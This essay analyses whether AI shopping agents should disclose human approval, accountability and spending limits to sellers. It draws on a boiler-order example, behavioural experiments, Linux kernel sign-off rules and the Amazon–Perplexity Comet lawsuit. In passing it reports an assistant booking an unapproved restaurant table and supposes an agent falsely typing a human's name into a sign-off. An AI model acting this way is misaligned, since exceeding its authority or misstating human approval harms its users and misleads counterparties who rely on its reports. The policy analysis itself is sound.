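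A firm that must name one primary party can also name whichever one suits it, because the firm writes the criteria. If a provider could write the criteria for its agent, it might name the customer whenever she had set any limit. Regulators would have to set the criteria, or at least require the provider to record both parties' contributions.

### Lamps on self-driving cars

People on the road can't check a report to learn whether a human is driving a car, so the car has to show them immediately. SAE International, an engineering standards body, recommends a marker lamp that lights up while the automated system drives. In December 2023 Mercedes-Benz received permission to use turquoise lamps for this purpose in California and Nevada.

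A lamp of this kind shows what the car is doing now, which makes it more informative than a certificate of the highest level of autonomy an agent can reach. The car also switches the lamp on automatically, so the driver can't forget to. But the lamp doesn't show whether the person behind the wheel is awake and ready to take over, the equivalent of supervising an agent.

Most of the public want to know when a car is driving itself. Tennant, Stares and colleagues (2022), in *Driverless Futures?*, compared surveys of the public in the UK and the United States with a shorter survey of experts. In the UK, 86% agreed that it "must be clear to other road users if a vehicle is driving ...", compared with 78% in the United States and only 46% of the experts. The British survey had 4,860 respondents, according to Space Daily's *UK public want self driving cars to be labelled*.

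Tennant and colleagues recruited only 80 experts, through their own contacts and specialist online forums. Almost 90% were men, and 74% had some role in developing self-driving cars. The exact figure of 46% therefore means little, though the gap is too wide to ignore. Many of these experts would have to install the labels or deal with their effects.

They may have good reasons for their doubts. Tennant and colleagues found that experts worried more than the public about pedestrians taking advantage of cautious self-driving cars. The mapping company HERE adds in *Debate worth having* that a label could suggest that other drivers, rather than the manufacturer, are responsible for avoiding a collision. An agent's disclosure could have both effects. A seller who learns that nobody is watching an agent might try to sell it an unnecessary extra. A provider might argue that a firm that knew no human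 had approved an order should have been more careful.

People can also want a label without understanding it. *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) reports that only 12.5% of the pedestrians questioned found such signals noticeable, and none knew what they meant. It recommends standardising the signals and teaching people about them. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) describes an experiment with 37 cyclists, most of whom wanted to be able to recognise automated vehicles, partly so that it would be clear who was accountable after an accident. Others thought a sign might distract them or preferred to treat all vehicles alike. The paper used ChatGPT to summarise the interviews, so the details deserve some caution.

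A line such as "human-approved" at the top of an email would be just as hard to interpret. British rules on car advertising suggest a remedy. Since July 2026, they have reserved terms such as "self-driving" and "driverless" for vehicles the authorities have authorised or listed, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles* (2026). A regulator could likewise reserve "approved by the customer" for orders the customer has seen in full.

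### A named human for every line of code

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, has used personal sign-offs since 2004. Everyone who contributes code adds a line beginning "Signed-off-by" with their name, certifying that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence.

The project has since written rules for code produced with AI. An AI agent may not add the sign-off line, because only a human can legally make that certification. The human who submits the code must review all of it and take full responsibility for it. A separate "Assisted-by" line names the AI tool and model version. The sign-off is the same however much of the code the AI wrote, and the "Assisted-by" line stays even after a human has reviewed the code. Maintainers can therefore see who is responsible for the code and that an AI helped write it. Article 50(4),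 by contrast, lets a publisher drop the AI label once an editor has taken responsibility.

An incident from before these rules shows why both lines are useful. In June 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin revealed that a language model had written a patch the project had already accepted under his name, the Linux news site LWN reported. Levin had reviewed and tested the code, but the maintainer who accepted it had not known about the AI, and nobody had noticed that a small performance optimisation had disappeared. The maintainer could tell from the sign-off whom to ask about the patch, but had no reason to look for the kinds of mistake that language models make.

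The sign-off is only a line of text, so an agent could break the rule and type a human's name. The kernel's maintainers have some protection because they deal with many contributors repeatedly and can refuse further work from anyone who abuses their trust. The heating firm has much less leverage because it may sell this homeowner one boiler in twenty years.

LLVM, a project that develops tools for building software, adds a test that doesn't depend on the sign-off. Its policy requires contributors to review AI-generated code themselves before asking anyone else to, and to be able to answer questions about it. A contributor who can't explain a change probably hasn't reviewed it properly. The heating firm could apply the same test by phoning the homeowner and asking which boiler she chose and where it will go. Her answers would show whether she knows about the order. She doesn't need to understand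 heating engineering to answer, and her agent can't answer for her if the firm reaches her directly.

### What kind of rule would suit agents

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 50(4) both remove a duty when an organisation involves a human. This can encourage real review, but it also gives the organisation a reason to count a glance as a review, and the organisation is usually the first to judge whether its review was good enough. The employers in the ICO's study did not have to be dishonest to get this wrong, because their managers really did click the buttons.

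A rule for agents could create the same incentive. If an agent had to disclose only that nobody had approved an order, its provider could avoid the disclosure by treating every tap on a screen as approval. The heating firm would then take the absence of a disclosure to mean that the homeowner had checked the order. Requiring an entry every time, as the trading rules and the kernel do, would be safer. The agent would state in every case whether the homeowner had confirmed this exact order, and the provider would keep a record of what she saw.

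These rules mostly bind organisations or contributors who have agreed to a project's terms. A homeowner can't be expected to write criteria for meaningful involvement or report her purchases to a regulator. The provider would have to do most of this work, since it designs the confirmation screen and can automatically record whether she used it.

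## Why a counterparty might be owed this information

A rule that made agents state in every order whether the customer had confirmed it would cost providers money and give strangers information about their customers. It therefore needs a justification. The case for it has four premises:

1. The information would change what a reasonable counterparty does.
2. The agent's side, meaning the principal and the provider, can supply it far more cheaply than the counterparty can discover it.
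3. Silence shifts a risk onto the counterparty without its consent.
4. Supplying it takes nothing that the agent's side is entitled to keep.

If all four premises hold for a fact, it is hard to see what would excuse withholding it. But they can hold for one fact and not another, so approval, accountability and limits must each be tested separately. The first three premises mainly concern the heating firm, while the fourth concerns the homeowner's privacy and bargaining position.

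### What it is worth to know about approval

Suppose a cancelled order costs the firm 1,500 euros for returning the boiler and for the fitter's lost days. Calling the customer costs 20 euros in staff time and always reveals a cancellation before the firm has spent anything else. Customers have not approved 30% of orders. They cancel 8% of these, and 1% of the orders they approved. These numbers are invented to illustrate the uses and limits of the information.

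| What the firm does | Cost of calls per order | Cost of cancellations per order | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls nobody | 0 | 46.50 euros | 46.50 euros |
| Calls everyone | 20 euros | 0 | 20 euros |
| Calls only customers who have not approved | 6 euros | 10.50 euros | 16.50 euros |

Without disclosure, the firm cannot tell which customers have approved their orders, so its best choice is to call everyone. Disclosure lets it call only the 30% who have not approved and accept a few cancellations among the rest. This saves the firm 3.50 euros per order, and customers who have already approved don't get a phone call.

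The disclosure saves the firm money only if it separates orders that are worth a call from orders that are not. A call is worth making when the expected loss from leaving an order unchecked is more than 20 euros. That loss averages 15 euros if the customer approved the order and 120 euros if she did not, so the firm calls only about unapproved orders. If both figures were above 20 euros, or both below, the firm would treat all orders alike and the disclosure would save it nothing.

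| Change to the example | What the firm does, whatever it learns about approval |
|---|---|
| A call costs 15 euros or less | Calls everyone |
| A call costs 120 euros or more | Calls nobody |
| A cancellation costs 2,000 euros or more | Calls everyone |
| A cancellation costs 250 euros or less | Calls nobody |
| Customers cancel at least 1.34% of approved orders | Calls everyone |

The information therefore matters most for medium-sized orders, because a firm would call the customer about a heat pump anyway and would not call about a thermostat. The saving also shrinks as agents become more independent, and would be only 50 cents if 90% of orders were unapproved.

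False statements can turn the saving into a loss. If 12% of the unapproved orders came with a false statement of customer approval, the firm would do slightly better by ignoring the statements and calling everyone. At 20%, a firm that trusted the statements would spend 22.50 euros per order, more than it spent with no disclosure.

The most doubtful assumption is that approved orders are so much safer. Approval should prevent cancellations by customers who never knew about the order, but it may do little about boilers that turn out to be unsuitable. When Dissanayake and colleagues observed people checking a coding agent's work, those people were about equally confident on every task, however many faults they missed.

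### Accountability and limits in the same example

If the firm knows who is responsible for an order, it may not need to know whether anyone approved it. If the firm could count on recovering 1,250 euros of its loss from a named person, each cancellation would cost it only 250 euros. An unapproved order would then carry an expected loss of 20 euros, the same as the price of a call, so the firm would have no reason to ask about approval. Knowing the person's name is worth this much only if the person can pay and the firm can collect cheaply. Either way, a reasonable firm would use the information, for example by asking for a deposit when nobody is responsible for the order.

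Limits matter less often. The firm will accept an order for 4,000 euros if the homeowner's limit is 4,500, whether or not it knows the limit, but it should stop and ask if her limit is 3,500. In both cases it only needs to know whether the order is within the agent's authority. Knowing the exact limit would mainly help the firm set a higher price, so the premise supports disclosing that an order is within the limit, but not the limit itself.

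### How people respond when they learn that they face an AI

Experiments show that people often treat an AI differently from a human, though not always for reasons that would justify a duty to tell them they are dealing with one. The newest, *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to split 12 points. Any two players could make a deal and leave out the third. Each player saw the others labelled "Human" or "AI", but every player was human and nobody knew their own label.

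In groups that included both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round than those labelled as human (0.73 pounds compared with 0.88). When human-labelled players faced one opponent of each kind, they first offered 2.4 points to the "AI" and 3.3 to the "human". The earnings gap was 0.16 pounds in groups told that the AIs acted independently and 0.15 in groups told that people might have delegated their decisions to the AIs. Telling players about possible delegation therefore made little difference, although Godazgar and colleagues could not quite rule out a small effect.

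This affects what counts as "reasonable" in the first premise. A firm that phones a customer because nobody has approved an order is protecting itself against a risk. A player who offers an AI fewer points may expect it to bargain differently, or may just feel that it deserves less. Only a response like the firm's gives the counterparty a good claim to the information.

People also respond more to learning what an AI is trying to do than to learning that it is an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political policy. The chatbot moved their opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label, and by a statistically equivalent 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. When participants also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the instruction to hide its aim, the shift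 fell to 6.3 points.

Almost everyone in that experiment recognised the chatbot without a label, so the label gave them no new information. It would inform the heating firm, which has only an email to go by. But the result suggests that once the firm knows it is dealing with an AI, learning what the agent may do will be more useful than further reminders that it is an AI.

In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) studied automated calls from a Chinese freight platform to 11,000 truck drivers. Drivers were about 11% less likely to respond if the caller began by disclosing that it was a chatbot. Filler words and interjections that made the caller sound more human reduced this effect. Those sounds contain no information about the job on offer, so part of the drivers' reaction to the disclosure had little to do with risk.

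Some experiments find no penalty. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), which shares two authors with the bargaining experiment, reports that when people saw only anonymous group results, cooperation depended on how the group behaved and not on the AI label. A review, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation.

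Disclosure can also leave both sides worse off. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, ran an online experiment with 3,552 people. Participants who knew that an AI was deciding for the other side were less fair, trusting and cooperative, and the outcomes were worse for everyone (Petrova, 2026, *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*). When participants were unsure whether an AI was involved, they behaved normally. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) raises a similar worry about its own negotiation experiment. AI proposals also benefited people who did not know an AI had made them, and those benefits might disappear if people were told.

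The largest effect among these experiments is now mainly of historical interest. In 2019, Luo and colleagues reported in *Machines vs. Humans* that purchases fell by more than 79.7% when a sales chatbot disclosed, before the conversation, that it was a chatbot. The experiment included more than 6,200 customers and used scripted phone calls by the chatbots of the time. Later experiments differ too much from it to establish a trend, but none of those above found an effect nearly as large.

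### How people respond to a human overseer

Far fewer experiments vary what people learn about the human behind an AI, and their results conflict. *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight?* (2026) gave readers the same investment report under four labels: written by a human, by an opaque AI, by an AI with a human supervisor, or by an AI whose workings were open to inspection. Readers found the report least credible when the label mentioned a human supervisor, but the differences were small and did not affect how people invested. In a second experiment, credibility depended mostly on whether readers believed that somebody competent had reviewed the work before they saw it.

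Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, found the opposite at a German savings bank. In autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT, they gave 130 customers money to invest in ten loans. Some customers received advice from an AI alone, and others from a banker who had used the AI and had the final say. Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when a banker was involved. On the four loans where both groups received identical advice, customers followed it in 68% of cases when it came from the AI alone and 79% when it came from a banker.

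The bankers had not made the recommendations more accurate. A follow-up online experiment suggested that customers trusted the banker emotionally and did not expect better predictions. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review of such research, concludes, much as Green does about government algorithms, that a human overseer can make people trust an AI more even when the overseer improves nothing.

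People also behave differently when they know a human may read their messages. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) studied 8,966 customers who contacted a telecoms company's chatbot in 2019. Some learned at the start that a human colleague would read any question the chatbot could not answer. These customers wrote longer messages, averaging 8.8 words instead of 7.1. The chatbot could handle fewer of them alone, so employees had to send 1.03 replies per chat instead of 0.74. If the heating firm knows that the homeowner reads its emails, it may likewise explain more and ask more questions, and she may have to answer them.

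None of these experiments tested a seller in the heating firm's position, who has an order and reliable information about whether the customer had seen it. They show that people react to information about human involvement, but not that they react sensibly. As applied to approval, the first premise therefore depends mostly on the reasoning in the boiler example and on a difference in cancellation rates that nobody seems to have measured.

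### Who can find out most cheaply

The general rule in contract law is that someone about to make a contract is "under no duty to disclose material facts known to him", according to the English textbook writer Treitel, quoted in *Culpable Silence*. If the homeowner knows that another firm charges more for the same boiler, she need not mention it.

The rule has exceptions. In American law, a person may have to speak up if silence would make an earlier statement misleading, if the two sides have a relationship of trust, or if the other side is mistaken about a basic assumption of the deal and keeping quiet would be bad faith. In *Obde v. Schlemeyer*, a case in the contracts casebook by Verkerke (2014), the sellers of an apartment building knew about termites that the buyers could not easily detect. The court held that the sellers should have told them. German law goes further and can require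 people to disclose facts that clearly matter to the other side's decision and that it cannot find out.

The exception for misleading statements already covers some of what agents write. If an agent tells the firm that its user has approved the order, and then accepts a more expensive flue without asking her, it has to correct the impression it gave. Accountability fits the exception for basic assumptions, because a firm that accepts an order assumes that a real customer is accountable for it. It is less clear that a firm assumes somebody has read the order, especially if the email is labelled as coming from an AI.

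*Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (Kronman, 1978) gives the best-known explanation of when people should be allowed to stay silent. Kronman distinguishes information found through deliberate search from information found by chance. A mining company would have little reason to pay for geological surveys if it had to tell every landowner what it found. He argues that the law should protect the profit from such searches, because otherwise people would produce useful information less often. This reason does not apply to information found by chance.

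Kronman's argument protects some of what the boiler agent knows. If the agent spent the night comparing forty offers, the homeowner should be able to keep the results to herself. But the argument does not cover her name or whether she tapped "confirm", because she knew both without searching and would not stop approving purchases just because the firm might learn that she does. Her spending limit is not the result of a search either, so if she may keep it secret, the reason must be her bargaining position.

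The difference in effort is greatest for accountability, because the homeowner can simply give her name, while the firm might need a registry and a court order to discover it. For limits, her agent can immediately compare the order with her instructions, which the firm can't do without her help. For approval, the agent can check its record instantly, while the firm has to spend 20 euros on a call.

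Stating how much human oversight an agent has costs little, but proving it is expensive, because providers, banks and sellers have to build systems before agents can send signed mandates. Large companies can spread that expense over millions of orders. For a small provider whose customers place a few hundred orders a year, a phone call may be cheaper.

A legal duty may not be necessary. If firms give faster service to customers whose approval is proven, those customers will want their agents to supply the proof, and firms can then treat an agent's silence as a sign that it has none. Economists call this unravelling. In the boiler example, it would produce the whole saving of 3.50 euros without any law. However, it works only if the proof is hard to fake and the firm knows that honest agents would normally provide it, and neither condition holds for email today.

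### The employee who does not mention her manager

When a property company's purchasing clerk emails an order for a boiler, she does not say whether her manager has approved it. Nobody thinks she is hiding something. The heating firm accepts the risk that she has made a mistake, as it does with every customer. If human employees don't have to say whether anyone has approved their orders, it seems unfair to demand more disclosure from an AI agent.

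One reply is that the clerk, unlike software, has to answer for her mistakes. She can also refuse instructions. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* points out that an artificial agent may carry out dishonest instructions that a human would reject. Most importantly, the clerk has read her own order, but when an agent orders within limits, there may be no human who has read the order.

A careless clerk sends a few bad orders to a few suppliers, but a faulty update to a popular agent could also send them to thousands of firms in an afternoon. Several might reach the same firm, and four cancellations in one week would cost it 6,000 euros. Knowing which orders nobody had approved would help the firm decide whom to call, unless the fault had also corrupted the approval records. But the firm did not cause the fault and cannot repair it, so the scale of the harm is a stronger argument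 for holding the agent's provider responsible than for disclosure.

These replies vary in strength from fact to fact and are strongest for accountability, where the comparison with employees favours disclosure. The clerk's email normally names her company, and if it did not, the firm receiving it could hold her responsible instead. An agent that conceals its principal removes this protection without the firm's agreement.

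Not disclosing whether the homeowner approved an order shifts less risk to the firm than it seems to. If the law treats the agent's order as her own, she owes the price even if she never saw the order, and the firm's only burden is collecting the money. The firm would bear some of the risk in any case, because EU consumer law often gives customers 14 days to withdraw from a purchase made at a distance, whether or not they approved it.

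Firms can also protect themselves without knowing whether a person approved an agent's action. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) describes an investor, Jason Yeh, who asked his AI assistant to look for available restaurant tables. It booked one, leaving him with a $200 cancellation fee he had never approved. The fee put the risk back on the person who had chosen to use the agent. The heating firm could ask for a deposit in the same way, though it might lose customers to a competitor that doesn't.

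Whether the firm has consented to the risk is also debatable. If an email is labelled as coming from an AI, the firm knows that a person may not have approved the order, and it can ask before accepting. But it cannot tell whether the risk of cancellation is 1% or 8%, and agreeing to a risk of unknown size is a weak form of consent. Customers who approve their orders never agreed to the risk, yet they face unnecessary phone calls and higher prices because of those who don't.

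Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, says in its principles for AI financial products that companies should clearly and continuously tell consumers when they are interacting with an AI, "including when human oversight is involved or absent". The principle protects the product's own users, who depend on its advice about their money. The heating firm does not rely on the homeowner's agent for advice, so the principle does not automatically extend to it. The wording would still suit agents well because, like the trading rules, it calls for a statement whether or not a human is overseeing the system.

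The third premise, applied to limits, depends on whether an order over the limit binds the homeowner, which is unsettled. If the order is binding, her silence does the firm little harm. Otherwise, the firm loses money because of a limit it could not have known about. Until the courts decide, the firm has a good claim to know whether an order is within the agent's authority, but a much weaker claim to know how much more the homeowner would have paid.

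## What disclosure costs the person behind the agent

The case for disclosure also depends on its fourth premise, that disclosure takes nothing the agent's side is entitled to keep. The homeowner could object that the heating firm has no right to know some things about her, that it could use her limit to charge her more, or that it might turn her away for using an agent.

### What an order reveals about a person

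A boiler order reveals little about the person behind it, but other errands reveal much more. Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with telling an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets the traveller to a job interview without her employer finding out. A full statement of that agent's authority would reveal her health, her budget and her job plans. The airline needs to know what kind of seat she requires, but not that she has an interview.

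Flanagan worries even more about linking. If an agent showed the same identifier to a heating firm, a pharmacy and a debt adviser, anyone who obtained their records could combine them into a picture of one person's life. Websites and advertisers already track people this way, and engineers have spent years trying to limit it. A website's operator can learn that a visitor is an agent without learning whose it is, but the information the operator requests to trust the agent may identify the user anyway.

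Several designs reduce these risks, though each leaves some information exposed.

| Design | What it hides | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|
| A different pseudonym for each counterparty | That two sellers have the same customer | The name, address or card number in the order; the registry also knows who is behind every pseudonym |
| Selective disclosure | The parts of a credential that this seller doesn't need | The credential itself can link two sellers' records |
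| A fresh proof for every seller | The link between two uses of one credential | Whatever the agent proves, and the time and internet address of the request |
| A record that a third party holds back | The details, until someone has good reason to see them | Everything, if the third party misuses or loses the record |

The payment protocol AP2 uses selective disclosure for its mandates. The signing software combines each hideable item with a random number, hashes the result and signs the list of hashes. To reveal one item, the agent sends the seller the item and its random number, and the seller checks that they produce the right hash. Without the random numbers, a seller could guess hidden items and check the guesses against the hashes. But every seller who receives the mandate sees the same signature, so two sellers could tell that they had dealt with the same person. The homeowner's app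 can prevent this by signing a separate copy for each seller, provided the agent also uses a new key each time.

These designs protect the homeowner less than they would protect someone reading a newspaper, because the fitter needs her address whatever her agent conceals. The greater risk to her comes from details the firm doesn't need. Her agent reveals very little by saying that she confirmed the order. But if an email containing her address also says she hasn't opened her agent's messages for a week, it suggests that her house is empty.

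### A seller who knows the limit

A firm that can read the homeowner's limit of 4,500 euros may raise its price from 4,000 to 4,500. She would then pay an extra 500 euros, far more than the 3.50 euros per order the firm saved in the earlier example by learning about approval.

She is entitled to keep this information private. Buyers don't have to reveal the most they would pay, and the firm doesn't have to reveal the least it would accept. A rule that made only buyers reveal their limit would transfer money to sellers without making any order safer.

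AP2 mostly protects her, because it keeps her limit in the payment mandate, which the firm doesn't receive. The seller's payment processor is one of the parties that verify that mandate, but it needs only the closed mandate for its check. The closed mandate contains the price and not the limit, so a careful agent would send nothing more. A large shop that processes its own payments could see the limit if the agent sent more than the closed mandate.

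Another solution is a cryptographic range proof, which would let the firm check that the limit covers the price without seeing the limit. A simple version needs only hashes. Counted in steps of 100 euros, the limit is 45 steps and the price is 40.

1. The homeowner's banking app picks a secret random number, hashes it, hashes the result, and continues until it has done this 45 times. It signs the last code and gives the agent the secret number.
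2. The agent hashes the secret number five times, because 45 minus 40 is five, and sends the firm the result together with the signed code.
3. The firm hashes what it received another 40 times. If it arrives at the signed code, the limit is at least 4,000 euros.

An agent with a limit of 3,500 euros would have a chain of only 35 steps. It would need a code from five steps before the secret number, and nobody can run a hash backwards to find one. The firm can't tell how many steps the agent took before sending its code, so it doesn't learn whether the limit is 4,000 euros or 9,000.

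A firm could still ask for proof at 4,300 euros, then at 4,600, and note when the proofs stop. The agent should therefore give proof only for an offer it has already decided to accept.

Even if the limit stays hidden, the homeowner might get a worse price merely because her email carries an AI label, as the experiment by Godazgar and colleagues suggests. She has a weaker claim to avoid this loss than to keep her limit secret, because avoiding the loss depends on the firm believing that it is dealing with a person.

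### Being turned away

A seller can easily refuse an agent that identifies itself. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and allow them only on the public parts of its site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). An agent that obeys can look at products but can't log in and buy one. Other sellers might let agents buy but add a fee or withhold a discount.

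Such rules would be hardest on people who depend on agents. Flanagan mentions users who need help with websites because of a disability. If a shop refuses all agents, a customer with poor eyesight might persuade it to make an exception, but she would have to tell it about her eyesight first.

People who use agents to compare prices would also lose. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the American digital rights group filed in a lawsuit between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, cites an estimate that airlines could raise some prices by more than 20% by undermining fare comparison services, costing consumers about $7.3 billion a year. The estimate predates shopping agents, but a shop that wants to avoid comparison has the same reason to block them.

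Some software works only if it doesn't identify itself. EFF's brief describes how ProPublica journalists wrote software that posed as an ordinary Amazon customer without a Prime subscription, and found that the site's ranking hid the best deals from many customers. If the software had identified itself, Amazon could have shown it a different page. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), filed with the Knight First Amendment Institute in the same case, argues that automated tools are often the only way to investigate platforms at the scale on which they operate. Both briefs oppose using hacking law against such tools and do not address disclosure rules in general, but their examples make a good case for exempting research from those rules.

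Sellers may also have good reasons to refuse an agent's order. A heating firm that has lost money on two such orders may want a phone call before it accepts a third, and it can't ask for one if it doesn't know the buyer is an agent. Lawmakers could let sellers ask for confirmation or a deposit while forbidding surcharges that don't reflect an extra cost. That would protect customers better than hiding the agent's involvement, though a customer would struggle to prove why a seller had turned her away.

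### Amazon's demand that Comet identify itself

Some people reject the duty to disclose altogether. In their view, an agent is its user's tool, like a browser or a password manager, and nobody has to tell a website which tools they are using. Amazon's lawsuit over Comet tested part of this view. Comet is Perplexity's browser, and its built-in assistant can shop for the user.

On 31 October 2025, Amazon's lawyer sent Perplexity a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025). According to the letter, Perplexity had agreed in November 2024 to stop placing orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Perplexity's Comet assistant in customers' own accounts, presenting itself as Google's Chrome browser. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the assistant and blocked it when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version that got around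 the block.

The disguise was the user-agent string, a line of text in which a browser identifies itself whenever it requests a page. PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* reports that Amazon's complaint alleged that Comet sent the same string as Chrome, while other browsers with agents used distinct ones. These strings have never been very accurate. Chrome's own contains the names of two competitors, Mozilla and Safari, for historical reasons. But Amazon had asked for a distinct name, so Perplexity knew that the name mattered.

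Kaba gives several reasons for Amazon's demand. Amazon wants to monitor agents and restrict those that harm customers. Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and it doesn't offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. Security researchers had shown that attackers could hijack Comet or lead it into phishing scams, and Amazon can't manage that risk if it can't distinguish the assistant from the customer. Amazon also compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should "operate openly" and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

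Perplexity publicly responded that Amazon cared more about showing people ads and "confusing offers" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). EFF points out that Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, covers only products sold on Amazon.

Security is Amazon's best reason for wanting disclosure. A shop that suspects an agent has been hijacked can ask the customer to confirm, but only if it knows an agent is there. The complaint about missed delivery options is weaker, since customers can decide for themselves whether an agent's convenience is worth an occasional worse deal. Amazon was also asking for more than a label, because its terms would have kept an honestly labeled assistant out of customers' accounts.

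### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's reply

EFF filed its brief on 8 April 2026, together with Mozilla, the AI research group EleutherAI and two other organisations. It describes Comet as three separate parts: an ordinary browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and Perplexity's servers, which work out what the assistant should do next. Only the browser communicates with Amazon, and the user's password stays on her device. EFF concludes that the user, not Perplexity, visits Amazon.

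The law at issue was the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 American statute against hacking. EFF argues that Congress wanted to punish break-ins, and that Amazon's reading would let any website outlaw screen readers, password managers or a competitor's price comparison tool. It adds that anyone can view most of Amazon's pages without logging in, so there is no barrier to break through. This argument doesn't cover the whole dispute, because Amazon objected mainly to what the assistant did inside password-protected accounts. EFF's account of how Comet works mattered more.

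### What the courts decided

On 9 March 2026 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in California, found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts with the user's permission "but without authorization by Amazon", according to MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. She issued a preliminary injunction that barred Perplexity's agents from the protected parts of Amazon's site and ordered the company to destroy the data it had collected there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The injunction never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, put it on hold on 17 March (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

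On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court held that "whoever" refers to people. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

The court then had to decide who had used the tool. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, and the user's browser then sends the resulting requests to Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, the court held that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. It distinguished an earlier case in which a company had directly caused messages to appear on Facebook.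 It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals, and courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Amazon's claim under California's computer crime law failed for the same reason.

Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the court found Amazon's evidence about worse prices and products weak and abstract, and its cybersecurity concerns unconvincing. The court said an injunction "would impair consumer choice". EFF, which welcomed the decision, notes that the court credited its brief with the clearest description of how Comet works.

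The holding covers only two computer crime laws and assesses only who was likely to win on the evidence so far. The result could be different for an agent that acts more independently, or whose provider's servers contact the website directly. The second possibility is important because many agents run in their provider's data centre rather than on the user's computer. The court also said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service.

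On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, FindLaw reports. On 10 September, the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon then turned to contract law. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, Meta's agent, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Muse's users saw a notice that an unauthorised agent violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon accuses Muse of not identifying itself and of apparently storing customers' login details. Meta had said in advance that Muse can use passwords but can't see them. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit.

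### Why the ruling does not settle what an agent should disclose

The Ninth Circuit's ruling on who had entered Amazon's computers did not decide what the visitor had to disclose. By the same reasoning, the court would have reached the same result if Comet had identified itself on every page, because the requests would still have come from the user's browser. The court also did not rule on Amazon's terms of service, which contain the company's demand for identification.

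Breaking terms like those can have serious consequences, as it did for hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the question of hacking law, but later that year the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray.

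Contract claims could also reach the people who use agents. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if the company is not responsible. He says people can't study the terms of every website they visit, but also that Amazon had made its wishes clear and that websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, the duty to disclose depends on whether a person is likely to read the message, not on whose computer sent it.

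The idea that an agent is a tool still has moral force outside computer law, but it justifies less than its defenders want. If the agent is the homeowner's tool, its order is her order, and the firm needs her name more than a description of her software. Comet's assistant also differs from a browser because it can continue without asking its user, so a click on "buy" no longer shows that a person chose to buy. The comparison with a browser is therefore convincing when an agent reads pages or compares prices, which commits nobody to anything, but much less convincing when it places an order that somebody else will spend money to fulfil.

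### What it costs small developers

EFF warns that if building a browsing tool risked prosecution, only "the well-resourced, the reckless, and the ignorant" would build one. In 2020 Facebook threatened the small company behind the Friendly Social Browser with hacking claims because its product changed how people experienced Facebook.

A duty to disclose is a much smaller burden than the threat of prison, and its main expense is proving that the oversight took place. If a system for signing and storing approvals cost 50,000 euros a year, a developer with two million customers would pay 2.5 cents per customer, while one with 2,000 would pay 25 euros. Costs would rise if the operator of every large website required a different format. Shared free software could remove much of the difference between large and small developers, but it wouldn't help a developer whose agent a website's operator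 refuses to approve.

Developers of open-source agents have a further problem, because anyone can edit the software and remove the disclosure label. A rule could reasonably require them to release an agent that discloses by default, but it could hardly hold them responsible for every altered copy.

### When a disclosure becomes a disclaimer

Disclosure can also harm the counterparty it is supposed to help. Suppose the boiler email ends with "An AI placed this order without human review, and the recipient should verify all details." If the homeowner later refuses the boiler, she and her provider can both argue that the firm had fair warning.

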